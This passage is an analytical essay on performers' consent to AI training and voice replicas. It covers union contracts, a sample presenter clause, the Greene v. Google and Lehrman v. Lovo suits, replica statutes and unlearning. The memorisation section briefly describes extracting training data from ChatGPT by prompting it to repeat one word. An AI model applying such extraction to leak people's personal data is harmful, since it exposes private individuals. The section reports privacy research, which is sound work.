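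Audition tapes have more protection from training than finished films. Under the 2026 agreement, producers may use a recording of an audition only for casting. SAGindie's *SAG-AFTRA TV/Theatrical Contract Updates (2026)* (2026), written for low-budget producers, states the same rule. The rule excludes training even if the contract doesn't mention AI, because it forbids every use but casting. Studios have no such restriction on films they own.

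#### Why the union did not win consent in 2023

Many members had wanted a ban on training. In its FAQs, SAG-AFTRA says it could not achieve one in that round of negotiations. Courts were still deciding whether training requires permission, and the US Copyright Office was studying the question. The unions for writers and directors had not won a consent requirement for training either. The writers had reserved the right to argue that training on their work breaks their contract or the law, and SAG-AFTRA said it kept the same right without writing it into the agreement.

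Labour law also limited what the union could insist on. Employers must bargain over wages, hours and working conditions, but bargaining over other matters is voluntary for both sides. A replica that takes an actor's place on set plainly affects working conditions. Selling access to an old film does so less obviously, and the union admitted that nobody was sure where mandatory bargaining ended.

The two sides also started far apart. According to the Authors Guild's *SAG-AFTRA Agreement Establishes Important AI Safeguards*, the studios wanted to scan extras, pay them for half a day and use the replicas for any purpose, including training. The Guild represents writers and sympathised with the actors, so its account may differ from the studios'. A union facing such demands may still reasonably focus most of its bargaining power on replicas.

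These explanations come from a union defending a compromise, but they are fairly credible because the union concedes that the deal lacked something members had asked for.

#### Whether the difference is justified

There are reasons to treat replicas and training differently. A replica shows a recognisable person in a new performance, and that person can judge whether the scene is acceptable. In training, one actor's work is usually a tiny part of the dataset, and the model may never produce anything that resembles the actor. If training required everyone's consent, an actor with a single line could also block a licence that the rest of the cast wanted.

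These are good reasons to decide about training collectively, but they do not justify letting the studio decide alone. Actors worry mainly that models will replace them, which one person's refusal does not prevent, as with the presenter's archive. A union could refuse for everybody or insist on a share of the money, but the 2026 agreement only lets it require a meeting.

The union gained more for a later stage, when a producer wants to cast a synthetic performer in a human role. Producers must now show that the synthetic adds "significant additional value" compared with both a human performer and a digital replica. If they break this rule, the union can seek damages greater than an actor's pay for the role. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections* reports that the union had been expected to propose a payment for every synthetic, known as the "Tilly Tax" after the AI-generated actress Tilly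 Norwood. Two studio sources said the studios would not consider it.

Neither side defined "significant additional value". Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, expects bargaining and arbitration to take about a month, and thinks the uncertainty alone will deter producers from using synthetics. That seems plausible while synthetics are rare. But once a few arbitrators have ruled, producers will know how much value the phrase requires, which may be less than the union hopes.

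### Commercials, video games and British television

SAG-AFTRA did secure a requirement of consent to training in its 2025 commercials contracts, which it negotiated with a committee that represents major advertisers and their agencies. The key points that SAG-AFTRA (2025) gave members before the vote state that nobody may use performers' data to train AI without their consent. An advertiser also needs consent to create a replica. To generate a performance with the replica, it needs informed consent and must pay one and a half times the session fee. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) adds that performers must have 48 hours' notice, or less if the advertiser hires them later than that. SAG-AFTRA announced that members approved the contracts by 96.90 per cent to 3.10 per cent.

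Advertisers may have agreed more easily because they had less to lose. A studio owns decades of films that an AI company might pay for, whereas an old commercial is worth little. Advertisers are also used to paying performers again when they run a commercial for longer, so making a further request is not unusual for them. The contract shows that employers can operate under a consent rule for training, though the studios might still reject one.

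SAG-AFTRA's members ratified a new video game contract in July 2025. In *Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement*, the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit considers the contract's AI terms more notable than its higher wages and new safety rules.

British actors have recently faced the same trade-off. Their union, Equity, negotiates with Pact, which represents film and television producers. During the talks, actors complained in an open letter, quoted by the broadcasting news site 4RFV, that productions had scanned thousands of performers without informed consent. They called AI training a "red line" for the union. In a non-binding ballot in December 2025, Equity asked members whether they would refuse to be scanned on set to secure protections. Turnout was 75.1 per cent, and 99.6 per cent of those who voted said yes.

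Under an offer that Equity and Pact announced in November 2026, producers would need permission for each project instead of the "blanket consent" mentioned in Cedar News' *Actors in UK to get more rights over their ‘digital replicas’* (2026). They would also have to pay performers for the use of replicas, restrict access to them, and not use them during a strike where consent is required. These terms are close to the American ones. Equity's general secretary, Paul W. Fleming, had described the SAG-AFTRA deal as "a clear global minimum standard", according to the law firm Wiggin.

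The offer contains no explicit protection against training, although Equity had asked for informed consent, according to *UK Equity Members Covered by Pact Film and TV Deals to Vote* (EconoTimes, 2026), which cites a Guardian report on what the union told its members. Equity still recommended acceptance. Fleming called the terms "the best AI provisions in the business" (Creamer, 2026, *Equity secures AI protections for performers*), but the American commercials contracts are better, at least on training.

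Almost 8,000 members could vote until noon on 30 November, and it is not yet clear whether they accepted the offer. If they did, it will apply from January 2027 to the end of 2029. The offer also raises minimum fees by 9 per cent for television and 24 per cent for the biggest films, so a vote in favour would be weak evidence of what members think of training.

An earlier Equity agreement, for Welsh-language television, may go further. It bars producers from digitally recreating, reusing or exploiting performances without prior informed consent, according to the Morning Star. A performer could argue that training a model on a performance exploits it, but a contract that explicitly covered training would avoid that dispute.

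Data protection law also covers British performers. A producer generally needs a lawful basis to license recordings for training, even if the union contract does not mention training.

### A clause for the radio presenter

Suppose the presenter's contract comes up for renewal and the station would like to keep its options open on AI. The contract could include this clause:

> **Recordings and voice**
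>
> (a) Broadcast. The Station may record the Programme and broadcast it on its own radio and streaming services.
>
> (b) Archive. The Station may keep all recordings of the Programme since 2009 in its public online archive. It may shorten them and repair the sound, but may not make the Presenter appear to say anything the Presenter did not say. It will post a machine-readable notice on the archive's website refusing AI training.
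>
> (c) Training. The Station may not train an AI model on the recordings, or supply them to anyone else for that purpose, unless the Presenter has signed a separate permission. The permission must state the developer, the model, its purpose and the Presenter's payment. It does not cover any other model and does not permit a replica.
>
> (d) Replica. The Station may not make or use a synthetic version of the Presenter's voice, by any method or from any recording, unless the Presenter has signed a separate permission. The permission must describe what the replica will say, on which programme and until what date. The Station will pay at least what the Presenter would have earned for the same work in person.
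>
> (e) Refusal. The Station will not ask for permission under (c) or (d) until both sides have signed this contract. It will not dismiss the Presenter, reduce the Presenter's work or refuse to renew this contract because the Presenter refuses permission.
>
> (f) Transfer and breach. The Station may transfer the recordings or a replica only to someone who has accepted this clause in writing. The Presenter may ask a court to stop a breach.

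Paragraph (b) gives the presenter some influence over robots.txt. Outside developers are not parties to the contract and can ignore it, but the station has to tell them that it refuses training.

Paragraph (c) covers training by the station as well as licences to others, and applies whether or not anyone pays. It therefore avoids the main gaps in the American duty to notify. It still allows the station to run a programme through subtitling software, because the software uses its model without training it. The station would have to check that the supplier does not keep the audio for later training.

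The words "by any method or from any recording" in paragraph (d) serve the same purpose as the 2026 rule on replicas made without a scan. Without them, the station could clone the presenter's voice from an interview the presenter gave to someone else and say it had never used the archive.

A permission under paragraph (d) might read: "The Station may use a synthetic version of my voice to read traffic reports on the overnight programme until 31 December 2027." This covers reports about roads built after the presenter signed. The station would have to ask separately for each other use, such as reading the weather, appearing on the breakfast programme or voicing a car dealer's advertisement straight after the traffic.

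Pay for using the replica should be based on the time the presenter would have spent doing the work, since the software takes only seconds. If the station would otherwise have booked the presenter for twenty overnight shifts at £150 each, it should pay at least £3,000. Paying by the minute of generated speech would make the replica so cheap that the station would have little reason to employ the presenter at night.

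Paragraph (f) allows a court order because damages are a poor remedy for misuse of a voice. If the station makes the replica endorse a politician, the presenter will want it off the air more than a payment months later. The American actors, by contrast, accepted money as the only remedy under their contract.

The clause covers only the presenter, so the station needs a separate basis for training on the voices of listeners who phoned in.

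### Consent as a condition of work

Many performers would object that none of this means consent is freely given. SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Consent* (2024), a bulletin on the 2023 agreement, tells members that a producer can refuse to hire someone who declines a scan. According to the union, producers did this before the agreement too, but less openly. Members now receive notice and can decide whether they want the job. An actor who needs the income, and who will probably face the same condition at the next few auditions, may not feel they have much choice.

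The GDPR supports the objection because it requires consent to be freely given. A European producer that hires only people who agree to be scanned could hardly rely on their consent as its legal basis.

Consent can still be morally valid when it is a condition of employment. Producers of a film shot at night can turn away actors who will not work at night, and those who accept have really agreed. The validity of consent depends on how closely the condition is connected to the job. If the script includes a fall that would kill a person, requiring a scan for that scene is much like requiring night work. Requiring a scan that the studio could use in any later film has no such connection, and resembles requiring the actor to lend the studio their car indefinitely.

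The American agreement roughly follows this distinction. A producer can require consent to a scan and to described uses in the film it is casting, but it generally has to wait to ask about other films. By then the actor has the job and loses only the extra fee by refusing. Some pressure remains, because the actor may want the producer to hire them again.

The 2026 agreement adds that producers must have an "articulable business reason" for a scan, but they do not have to volunteer it when they hire someone. An actor who wants to know the reason has to ask, which can be hard on the first day of a job.

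The union's best reply is that actors could obtain less without it. Before 2023, some contracts had fine print allowing the use of an actor's "simulated likeness and voice". The union considered such lines void, but no arbitrator had ruled on them, and an extra who questioned one on set would have had very little bargaining power. Under the agreement, an extra receives notice and, if scanned on a day without other work, a day's pay. The extra must also be asked again before the replica is used in another film.

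Minimum terms also stop performers from undercutting one another to win work. But an actor who refuses to be scanned can still lose the part to one who agrees, whatever the minimum rate. Collective refusal might change that. In Equity's ballot, about three-quarters of the members eligible to vote said they were prepared to refuse scanning, and a producer could not easily replace them if they all did. Nobody has yet had to act on the ballot, but it may have done more to make refusal possible than any definition in a contract.

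A union also decides for members who did not vote, and more than 80 per cent of SAG-AFTRA's members did not vote in 2026. The main difficulty with consent assemblies was that one person cannot waive another's rights. This problem is less serious here because most of the agreement restricts producers and leaves each performer to say yes or no. It remains where the contract lets producers act without asking, as it does for some alterations and, until July 2027, for dubbing. In those cases the union has given something up for every member, and its authority to do so comes from labour law, not from each member's consent.

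None of these contracts covers a presenter at a small station without a union. That presenter can copy the clause above, but the station has little reason to accept paragraph (e) from one person.

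## Judging whether an output imitates a person without permission

A radio presenter whose contract does not mention replicas can still object to a synthetic voice that sounds like them. In the United States, the presenter would usually rely on the right of publicity, which comes mostly from state law and protects against commercial use of a person's identity without permission. David Greene is now relying on this right against Google. He hosted *Morning Edition* for eight years, according to NPR's *Former 'Morning Edition' host accuses Google of stealing his voice* (2026).

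### The voice in NotebookLM

Google's NotebookLM turns a user's documents into a podcast in which two synthetic hosts, a man and a woman, discuss them. In *Greene v. Google LLC*, a complaint filed in a California court on 23 January, Greene (2026) alleges that the male host has his "sound, tone, cadence, and mannerisms".

Greene alleges that Google trained on his recordings. He also alleges that Google deliberately made the host sound like him, "regardless of the precise technical means used". The second allegation could be true even if the first is false, so each needs its own evidence.

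Greene relies mainly on other people's reactions to show that the voice resembles his. Friends asked him whether he had licensed his voice to Google, TheWrap reports. A reviewer for the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation, wrote in October 2024 that one host "sounded eerily like former 'Morning Edition' host David Greene". This is good evidence because the reviewer had nothing to gain and wrote it more than a year before the lawsuit. But millions of people have used NotebookLM, and those who noticed no likeness had no reason to write to Greene. Another review he cites, from a travel technology site, compares the podcast to "your typical NPR explainer", which describes a kind of programme rather than one person's voice.

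Greene hired a voice-recognition company, which compared the AI host's voice with his broadcasts. It reported a confidence of 53 to 60 per cent, on a scale from −100 to 100, that Google had trained on his voice. The company treats anything above 50 as "relatively high" evidence that two samples come from the same speaker. It also compared the host's voice with those of other NPR presenters and found little or no similarity.

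That last comparison used cosine similarity. Software reduces each recording to a list of numbers that describes the speaker, then treats the two lists as arrows *a* and *b*. The similarity is *a·b* / (|*a*||*b*|), which is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. It measures how alike two voices are but cannot show why they are alike. A Google model should score well whether Google trained it on Greene or on an actor who sounds like him.

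Kim and colleagues' experiment with VoiceBox showed that a voice can be in a model's output without having been in its training data, contrary to Greene's argument. The comparison with other presenters rules out the possibility that the host just has a general NPR sound, but it does not show how many unrelated men would score as high as Greene. If one in 1,000 would, then about 20 of every 20,000 men who speak for a living would match the host by chance, and friends of the most famous one would tell him about the resemblance.

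Google told TheWrap that the allegations were "baseless" and that it had hired an actor to train the tool. The simplest check would be to run the same comparison on the actor's recordings. If the actor scored far above Greene, Google's account of the training would very probably be right. By the end of October 2026, no court had decided which account was true.

### Why a paid actor may not settle the matter

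Two American singers won cases over human imitations of their voices. In the mid-1980s, Ford's advertising agency wanted Bette Midler to sing "Do You Want to Dance" in a car commercial, but her manager refused. The agency had a licence for the song, so it hired one of her former backing singers and told her to sound as much like Midler's record as possible. In *Midler v. Ford* (1988), the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, which includes California, held that Midler had a claim. Its rule applies when a seller deliberately imitates a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product.

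*Waits v. Frito-Lay* (1992) concerned a Doritos commercial. The advertising agency modelled it on a song by Tom Waits, who refused on principle to appear in advertisements, and hired a singer who could imitate his gravelly voice. A jury awarded Waits $375,000 in compensation and $2 million in punitive damages for the imitation, and the Ninth Circuit upheld both sums.

Neither advertiser used the singer's recording in its commercial. The imitators had agreed to perform and were paid, and in Midler's case the song's owner had also agreed, but the singers whose voices audiences thought they heard had not. By the same reasoning, Google's actor can permit the use of the actor's own voice but cannot waive any right Greene may have.

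The rule applies only to deliberate imitation. This protects people like the actor, who must be able to earn a living with their own voice even if it happens to sound like Greene's. If Google chose the actor without thinking of Greene, it is hard to see how it wronged him. The best evidence of intent would be the casting brief, the notes the actor received in the studio, and whether anyone played the actor Greene's programmes.

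A person's earlier refusal can also be evidence that an imitation was deliberate. Scarlett Johansson said in 2024 that OpenAI had released an assistant with a voice like hers after she had repeatedly turned down its requests for a licence. Greene has no such evidence, since he says Google never approached him.

If an actor supplied the voice, as Google says, part of Greene's case could still fail. California's publicity statute, section 3344 of the Civil Code, forbids knowingly using another person's "voice" in products or advertising without consent. The *Midler* court read "voice" as the person's actual voice, so it did not apply the statute to a sound-alike. Midler won under the common law, the rules judges have developed in earlier cases. Greene has brought both statutory and common-law claims, and the common-law claim looks much safer if the voice is an actor's.

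### What the courts have decided about Greene's claims

On 2 March 2026 Google moved the case to federal court. It argued that Greene was really complaining about copied recordings, and that federal copyright law therefore displaced his state-law claims. Google (2026) also reserved all its defences, so it could still deny that it had copied anything.

The argument could have ended the case, because copyright law lets anyone make a new recording that imitates an old one, however closely. The organisations Greene worked for may also own most of the copyright in his broadcasts, just as the friend who photographed the runner owned the picture.

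The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's decision in *Greene v. Google LLC* (2026) rests on the distinction between a model's input and its output. Greene's claims concern the output, a voice that allegedly sounds like his, and copying is at most how Google produced it. Copyright covers works fixed in a recording or on paper, but no recording can contain a whole voice, because the person can always say something new. Judge Charles Breyer rejected the copyright argument on 23 July and returned the case to the state court.

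Google replied that the case looked "nothing like" *Midler*, where a human imitated the voice. Breyer answered that the rule in *Midler* concerns imitation of a voice, whoever or whatever produces the imitation.

In *Laws v. Sony*, a singer's publicity claim failed because it rested entirely on a sample of her recorded song, which made it a matter for copyright. Oddly, a presenter in Greene's position may therefore have a stronger publicity claim against a company that clones the voice than against one that reuses the actual tapes.

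Boies Schiller Flexner, the firm that represents Greene, called the ruling an early victory. The ruling decided only which court should hear the case. Federal judges resolve doubts about such transfers in favour of the state court, and Breyer did not consider Google's separate request to dismiss the claims.

Google then filed a demurrer, an objection that a complaint would fail even if every fact in it were true. Coats (2026) reported on 29 October, in *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court*, that a California judge had overruled it. The case can now proceed to the evidence, but Greene has not yet proved either the training or the imitation.

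People who complain only about training may find Breyer's distinction less helpful. He noted that Greene's unfair competition claim would fall under copyright law to the extent it relied on copying itself. Book narrators and others have sued Google and Meta, alleging that the companies used their voices to develop AI. Both companies have asked judges to dismiss the suits, according to MediaPost's *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (2026).

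Permission to train and permission to imitate are therefore legally separate too, and a licence for one is not in itself a defence to a claim about the other.

### Recordings sold for research

Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, two voice actors in New York, are in a dispute with Lovo, a company whose service reads text aloud in synthetic voices. Unlike Greene, who nobody claims agreed to anything, the actors did agree to something, and the dispute is about what their agreement covered. The facts below come from the actors' complaint, which a judge has to accept as true at this early stage.

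In May 2020 an anonymous user of Fiverr, a website for freelance work, asked Lehrman to record some scripts for "research purposes only". Lehrman asked for a guarantee that the recordings would be used only for that project. The user gave it, and Lehrman delivered the recordings for $1,200. Sage had received a similar request in October 2019, for what the buyer called test scripts for radio advertisements. The buyer told her twice that the recordings would stay inside the company and "not require rights of any sort", and paid her $400.

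Both buyers worked for Lovo. The actors found this out after hearing a podcast with a narrator who sounded exactly like Lehrman. Lovo was selling Lehrman's voice to subscribers as "Kyle Snow" and Sage's as "Sally Coleman", and had played Sage's real and cloned voices side by side in a pitch to investors. When the actors' lawyers wrote to Lovo, it confirmed that it had made both characters from the Fiverr recordings and called this use "fully permissioned". It also said that the voices had sold badly and that it had removed them, though the actors dispute that it did so.

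Oetken (2025), in *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc*, ruled on 10 July 2025 on which of their claims could go ahead.

The contract claims survived because the messages set out what Lovo was buying, for how much and with what restrictions. Lovo objected that New York law requires a signed document for such agreements, and that its employees had not used their names. Oetken thought a chat message from a screen name could be enough. He also pointed out that Fiverr's standard terms were the only plausible source of any right Lovo had to use the recordings as it did.

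On the Evidential Account of consent, Lovo's position is very weak. Standard terms that every user of a website accepts are some evidence of what Lehrman permitted, but a direct answer to a direct question is much better evidence. Lehrman may have permitted some training, since a company could train an experimental model as internal research. He clearly did not permit a product that would let strangers generate any speech they liked in his voice.

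The publicity claims survived under sections 50 and 51 of New York's Civil Rights Law, which prohibit using a person's voice for advertising or trade without written consent. According to Fredrikson (2025), the court held that the state's newer provision on digital replicas could plausibly cover a cloned voice even without a picture of the person. The ruling matters to people less famous than Midler because Lehrman and Sage are working actors whom few listeners could name. Pollock Cohen's *Lovo To Face New York Civil Rights Law Claims* (2025) reports that their claim under New York's law on deceptive business practices also went ahead.

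Most of the federal claims failed. A trademark identifies where a product comes from, and Oetken observed that this function fits performers badly because a performer's identity is also the product. He dismissed the copyright claims about outputs that merely mimicked the actors' voices, but let the actors rewrite their claims about training, according to Crowell & Moring's *Fundamental Copyright Principles Underscored in AI Context* (2025). The one copyright claim that survived immediately concerned an original recording that Lovo had allegedly played in its promotional material, beyond what the licence allowed.

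Breyer and Oetken, on opposite coasts, both treated voice imitation as a matter for state law on personal identity. Under that law, protection depends heavily on where a person lives.

### Digital replica laws

Several legislatures have written rules specifically for computer-made copies of people. The table compares these rules with the older publicity statutes in New York and California, which still apply to many of the same cases.

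| Law | Whom it protects | What consent must specify | Main exemptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024 | Everyone, famous or not, including against simulations of their voice | No required detail | News, commentary, satire and parody, as far as the US Constitution protects them |
| New York's Civil Rights Law | Living people, plus some performers and public figures for 40 years after death | Must be in writing for living people, with no required detail | News, and most uses outside advertising and trade |
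| California's Civil Code | Living people, plus well-known people for 70 years after death, with specific rules on their replicas | No required detail | News, sport and political campaigns, plus satire and parody for replicas of the dead |
| Contract rules in California and New York, in force since January 2025 | People whose contract lets a replica do work they would have done in person | A "reasonably specific description" of the uses, unless the person had a lawyer or a union | None for parody or news, since the rules concern only contracts |
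| Danish government's proposal of 2025 | Everyone, until 50 years after death, against realistic imitations that someone shares with the public | No required detail | Satire, parody and social criticism, unless they seriously mislead |
| US NO FAKES bill, as introduced in April 2025 | Everyone, with rights that can continue after death | Signed, with a reasonably specific description of the uses, for at most ten years | News, documentary, criticism, satire and parody |

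None of these laws makes protection depend on what a model was trained on. Tennessee's definition of a voice, for example, covers any sound that people can readily attribute to a particular individual, whether it is the real voice or a simulation.

The laws differ more on what counts as consent. In Tennessee, a presenter who signed "the company may use my voice" might have permitted almost anything. In California or New York, a presenter with no lawyer or union could argue that such a clause is too vague to let the company use a replica for their shifts. Those states' contract rules share a phrase with the actors' union agreement. The rules help most where no union exists, but they only make a bad clause unenforceable and don't require anyone to offer a better one.

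The NO FAKES bill would limit consent to ten years, which partly addresses Pistilli and Trevelin's worry that consent weakens over time. But speech technology can change a lot in ten years, so a presenter would do better to agree to two years.

Tennessee's act also covers companies whose tools have the primary purpose of producing particular people's voices or likenesses without authorisation. A general speech model probably falls outside this, because most people use it for other things. If so, product safeguards against impersonation matter more than liability for the tool.

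Critics worry that such laws will give celebrities and their heirs control over jokes, biographies and news. The exemptions are supposed to prevent that, but a small satirist may not be able to afford a court case to prove that one applies. The danger is greatest where a law covers more than realistic copies, because it could then restrict cartoonish impressions that deceive nobody.

### Working through a case

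Suppose a car dealer runs a radio advertisement with a synthetic voice, and a regional presenter's friends assume that the presenter recorded it. If the presenter has signed an agreement, the first step is to check whether it permits this use. If no permission applies, the presenter has to show that the voice is recognisably theirs.

#### Recognisability

The fairest test uses people who already listen to the presenter, because a test on a national sample would protect only people who are nationally famous. The researcher plays them the voice and asks who is speaking, since asking "Is this the presenter?" would suggest the answer. The script should avoid catchphrases and local references so that listeners can go only by the sound.

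A control is essential because some listeners will name the region's best-known voice whatever they hear. If 40 out of 100 listeners name the presenter after hearing the advertisement, and 5 out of 100 do so after hearing an unrelated speaker, the voice accounts for roughly 35 of the 40 answers. Nobody has published such a test for NotebookLM, though it would be much more informative than the messages Greene received or the forensic score.

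#### Evidence of copying

The presenter next needs evidence of how the dealer made the voice. Modern cloning leaves records, such as an uploaded clip, a file name or a prompt that contains the presenter's name. Lovo admitted which recordings it had used, so the dispute in that case is about permission. Google denies using Greene's recordings, so he will need its internal documents.

Without such records, a court can infer copying from a close resemblance together with a motive. A dealer who advertises in the presenter's region has an obvious motive to imitate a trusted local voice, while a company on another continent that picked a stock voice from a menu probably does not.

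#### Commercial use

The right of publicity mainly covers advertising and products. The dealer's advertisement and Lovo's sale of the voices themselves are clear cases. Google can say it sells a research tool and not Greene's voice, but the hosts are part of what users get. Greene points out that Speechify, a text-to-speech company, signed contracts with Gwyneth Paltrow and Snoop Dogg for their voices, which is good evidence that a recognisable voice has a market price.

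Suppose someone instead clones the presenter's voice and sends the station's manager a fake confession. This may do more harm than the dealer did, but nobody has sold anything, so the presenter would need another claim, such as defamation or, if the sender also published the clip, a law like the Danish proposal that does not depend on trade.

#### Parody, news and other expression

An imitation can be legitimate even if it is recognisable, deliberate and profitable. A comedian may use the cloned voice to mock the station's obsession with roadworks, and a news programme may play the dealer's advertisement in a report about cloning. The *Midler* court distinguished uses with an informative or cultural purpose from those that merely exploit the person.

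One way to apply this is to ask whether the work needs this particular person. The comedian's joke is about the presenter and would make no sense in another voice. The dealer's advertisement would give the same information about cars if a stranger read it, and a pun at the end would not make it parody. A NotebookLM podcast is also expression, but it is about the user's documents. If Greene proves that Google deliberately imitated him, Google will find it hard to argue that a summary of somebody's lecture notes had to sound like Greene.

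Labels reduce deception but do not replace permission. If the dealer adds "this voice is AI-generated", listeners may no longer believe that the presenter endorsed the cars, but the dealer is still using the presenter's appeal to sell them.

### Why style is treated differently

The law generally allows copying a style, whether a trainee or a model does it. A presenter learns many habits, such as asking short questions, from older broadcasters, so giving one presenter a right over those habits would restrict everyone who comes later. A voice is different because listeners use it to tell who is speaking, and copying it can make them believe a particular person said something.

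Frito-Lay argued that it had copied only Waits's style, which anybody may do. The trial judge told the jury to consider Waits's voice, and whether people who knew it would have believed he was singing. This test is sensible, but it does not completely separate voice from style. Waits's rasp comes partly from his body and partly from technique, and Greene's complaint lists cadence and mannerisms alongside sound.

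Speech software makes it possible to test the sound of Greene's voice separately from his way of talking. One version of a clip could keep the sound of his voice but read the text flatly, while another kept his rhythm and verbal tics but used a different speaker's sound. If listeners named Greene only for the flat version, they would be identifying him by the sound of his voice. If they named him only for the other version, he would be asking for control over a way of talking, and the review about the "typical NPR explainer" suggests that much of it is common to public radio in general.

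Listeners might also identify him only when they heard the voice and style together. Distinguishing voice from style would then not settle the case, and a court would have to ask whether the combination identifies one person. The Ninth Circuit did something similar in *White v. Samsung* (1992). Samsung had advertised with a robot in a blonde wig and evening gown, standing beside a game board like the one on *Wheel of Fortune*. The robot had neither the face nor the voice of Vanna White, the programme's hostess, but viewers could tell it depicted her, and the court let her claim proceed.

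Judge Alex Kozinski objected that this would let celebrities control anything that reminded the public of them. His objection is persuasive, because viewers recognised White but can hardly have thought that she was the robot or had agreed to appear. A narrower rule would cover only outputs that the audience could mistake for the person's own performance. Midler and Waits would still win under that rule, but White would lose.

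Jason Isbell and several other musicians have brought a proposed class action against Suno, which makes an AI music generator, accusing it of exploiting their "identifying attributes", according to Law360's *Jason Isbell Says Suno Exploits Identities Like 'The Borg'*. If Isbell's listeners mistake the singer in a Suno song for him, his position is close to Midler's. If the song only has similar chords and subjects, his claim would also cover much of country music, including songs by people who don't know his work.

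Readers may recognise a well-known columnist's prose without hearing a voice, but an essay that openly imitates the columnist is ordinary pastiche. It becomes wrong when somebody publishes it under the columnist's name, whether a model or a human ghostwriter wrote it.

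## Withdrawing consent after a model has been trained

In the email it could send to members, the forum's operator promises to delete a member's messages from its training data on request, but warns that it might not be able to remove their effect from a finished model. Suppose the forum poster agrees and the operator trains its model. A year later, the poster is looking for a new job and withdraws consent.

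Under the GDPR, people can withdraw consent at any time. Withdrawal applies only to the future, so it does not make the earlier training unlawful. The right to erasure in Article 17 then requires the developer to delete the data, unless it has another legal basis for keeping them or an exception applies. The developer has one month to respond, or three if the request is complex. People whose messages were scraped on the basis of legitimate interests have no consent to withdraw. They usually have to object to the processing, or show that it was unlawful, before they can demand erasure.

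A poster who withdraws consent might want the operator to delete their messages from the dataset, remove what the model's parameters retain of them, or stop the model from repeating them. Doing one does not achieve the others. Deleting the messages from the dataset keeps them out of later models but leaves the current one unchanged, and a model can stop repeating a message that its parameters still contain.

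The dataset is the easiest to deal with, because the operator can search it by username. But a developer that scraped the forum may not know whose data it holds. France's data protection regulator, the CNIL, does not require developers to keep names just to answer people's requests about their data, but people can identify themselves by supplying a username or a page address (*Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights*, 2026). The developer may still miss copies, such as replies in which other patients quoted the poster.

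### How much personal data models memorise

In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues got GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to output hundreds of passages from its training data word for word, including names, phone numbers and email addresses. Two years later Milad Nasr and colleagues spent about $200 to extract more than 10,000 passages from ChatGPT by asking it to repeat one word forever. Large commercial models can still reproduce training text almost verbatim, according to *An Information Bottleneck for Post-hoc Memorization Mitigation in LLMs* (2026).

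Researchers usually test for memorisation by giving a model the start of a document and comparing its continuation with the original. A match is not always evidence of memorisation, and *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) criticises studies that count very short passages, which a model could predict anyway, or that use prompts containing the answer. For a match to count, the model must also produce the passage with a high enough probability. If it gives each of 50 word fragments a probability of 0.9, the probability of the whole passage is 0.9⁵⁰, or about once in 200 attempts. At 0.2 per fragment, it would be about 10⁻³⁵. A model that produces a long, unpredictable passage even once in 200 attempts has therefore almost certainly memorised it.

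Many studies let the model choose only the most likely fragment at each step, so they miss any memorised passage containing a fragment that is not the model's first choice. The model may still produce such a passage if it sometimes picks less likely fragments, as chatbots usually do. A passage with a 1 per cent chance of appearing in one answer has a 63 per cent chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of appearing at least once in 100 answers. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites estimates that language models memorise between 0.1 and 10 per cent of their training sequences, and warns that a failed extraction does not prove that a model has memorised nothing. If each of the poster's forty messages counted as one sequence, these rates would imply between 0.04 and 4 memorised messages. The lower end is more plausible for messages that appear online only once, because *Characterizing Memorization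 in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that memorisation increases with repetition and model size.

These estimates cover all kinds of text. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looks specifically at email addresses and phone numbers in 32 languages. It uses three open models whose training data are public, so each result could be checked. Given the preceding 100 tokens (words or parts of words), the largest model correctly completed 1.08 per cent of email addresses and 0.23 per cent of phone numbers.

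Luo and colleagues then measured how much of each answer already appeared in the prompt, dividing the length of the longest string the two shared by the length of the answer. This overlap averaged 0.90 for the email addresses the model got right and 0.50 for those it got wrong. When they counted only cases with an overlap below 0.5, the success rate fell to nearly zero. The model had mostly guessed addresses from names, and in many of the cases where it got a phone number right, the prompt contained a fax number that differed by a digit or two.

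They also tested eight methods of detecting whether a text containing an email address had been in the training data. The methods scored between 0.5 and 0.6, where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. A person who suspects that a model was trained on their messages therefore has little chance of proving it from the model alone.

This is good evidence that earlier studies overstated how many contact details models memorise. It is weaker evidence about the forum, because the models were older and fairly small, and an account of an illness is a different kind of text from a phone number. Luo and colleagues also did not test fine-tuning, which an operator might well use on its own forum. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) tested it and found that fine-tuned models predicted personal details more confidently. It also found that the number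 of times a detail appeared in the data poorly predicted whether the model would leak it, so the poster cannot assume that mentioning the operation only once will keep it from leaking.

The model predicted addresses it had never seen about as well as those in its training data when the prompts gave similar clues. Withdrawing consent and having an address deleted from the training data therefore gains a person nothing if the model can still guess it.

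### Retraining from scratch

Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, explain that nobody can find one training example in a model's parameters and delete it like a row in a database. The surest remedy is to delete the example from the dataset and train a new model on the rest. Researchers often call this the "gold standard" of unlearning, the effort to remove the influence of chosen data from trained models.

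Retraining costs about as much as the original training, but a developer can spread the cost over many requests by collecting them and retraining periodically. CNIL accepts this approach and suggests filtering the model's outputs in the meantime if the next retraining would come after the legal deadline.

CNIL also lets controllers refuse a request if the remedy would be disproportionate. In one of its examples, a politician or other public figure asks to be removed from a large language model that correctly describes their role, and the developer may in principle refuse because retraining is so expensive. In another, a model for insurers reveals how much a particular person received for a claim, and the developer must in principle offer a solution. The poster's case is much closer to the insurance claim, since the information is sensitive and the public does not need it.

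A developer can show that retraining has worked with just a record of what was in the new dataset, but that record doesn't prove anything about the model's outputs. Bogen and colleagues describe CommonCanvas, an image model trained only on openly licensed pictures, which can still draw Mickey Mouse because people openly licensed their holiday photographs from Disney World. They also imagine a model that has learned from many similar people and infers someone's health from details in the prompt. An employer who described the poster's diet and sick leave to a retrained model might still get the answer "Crohn's disease".

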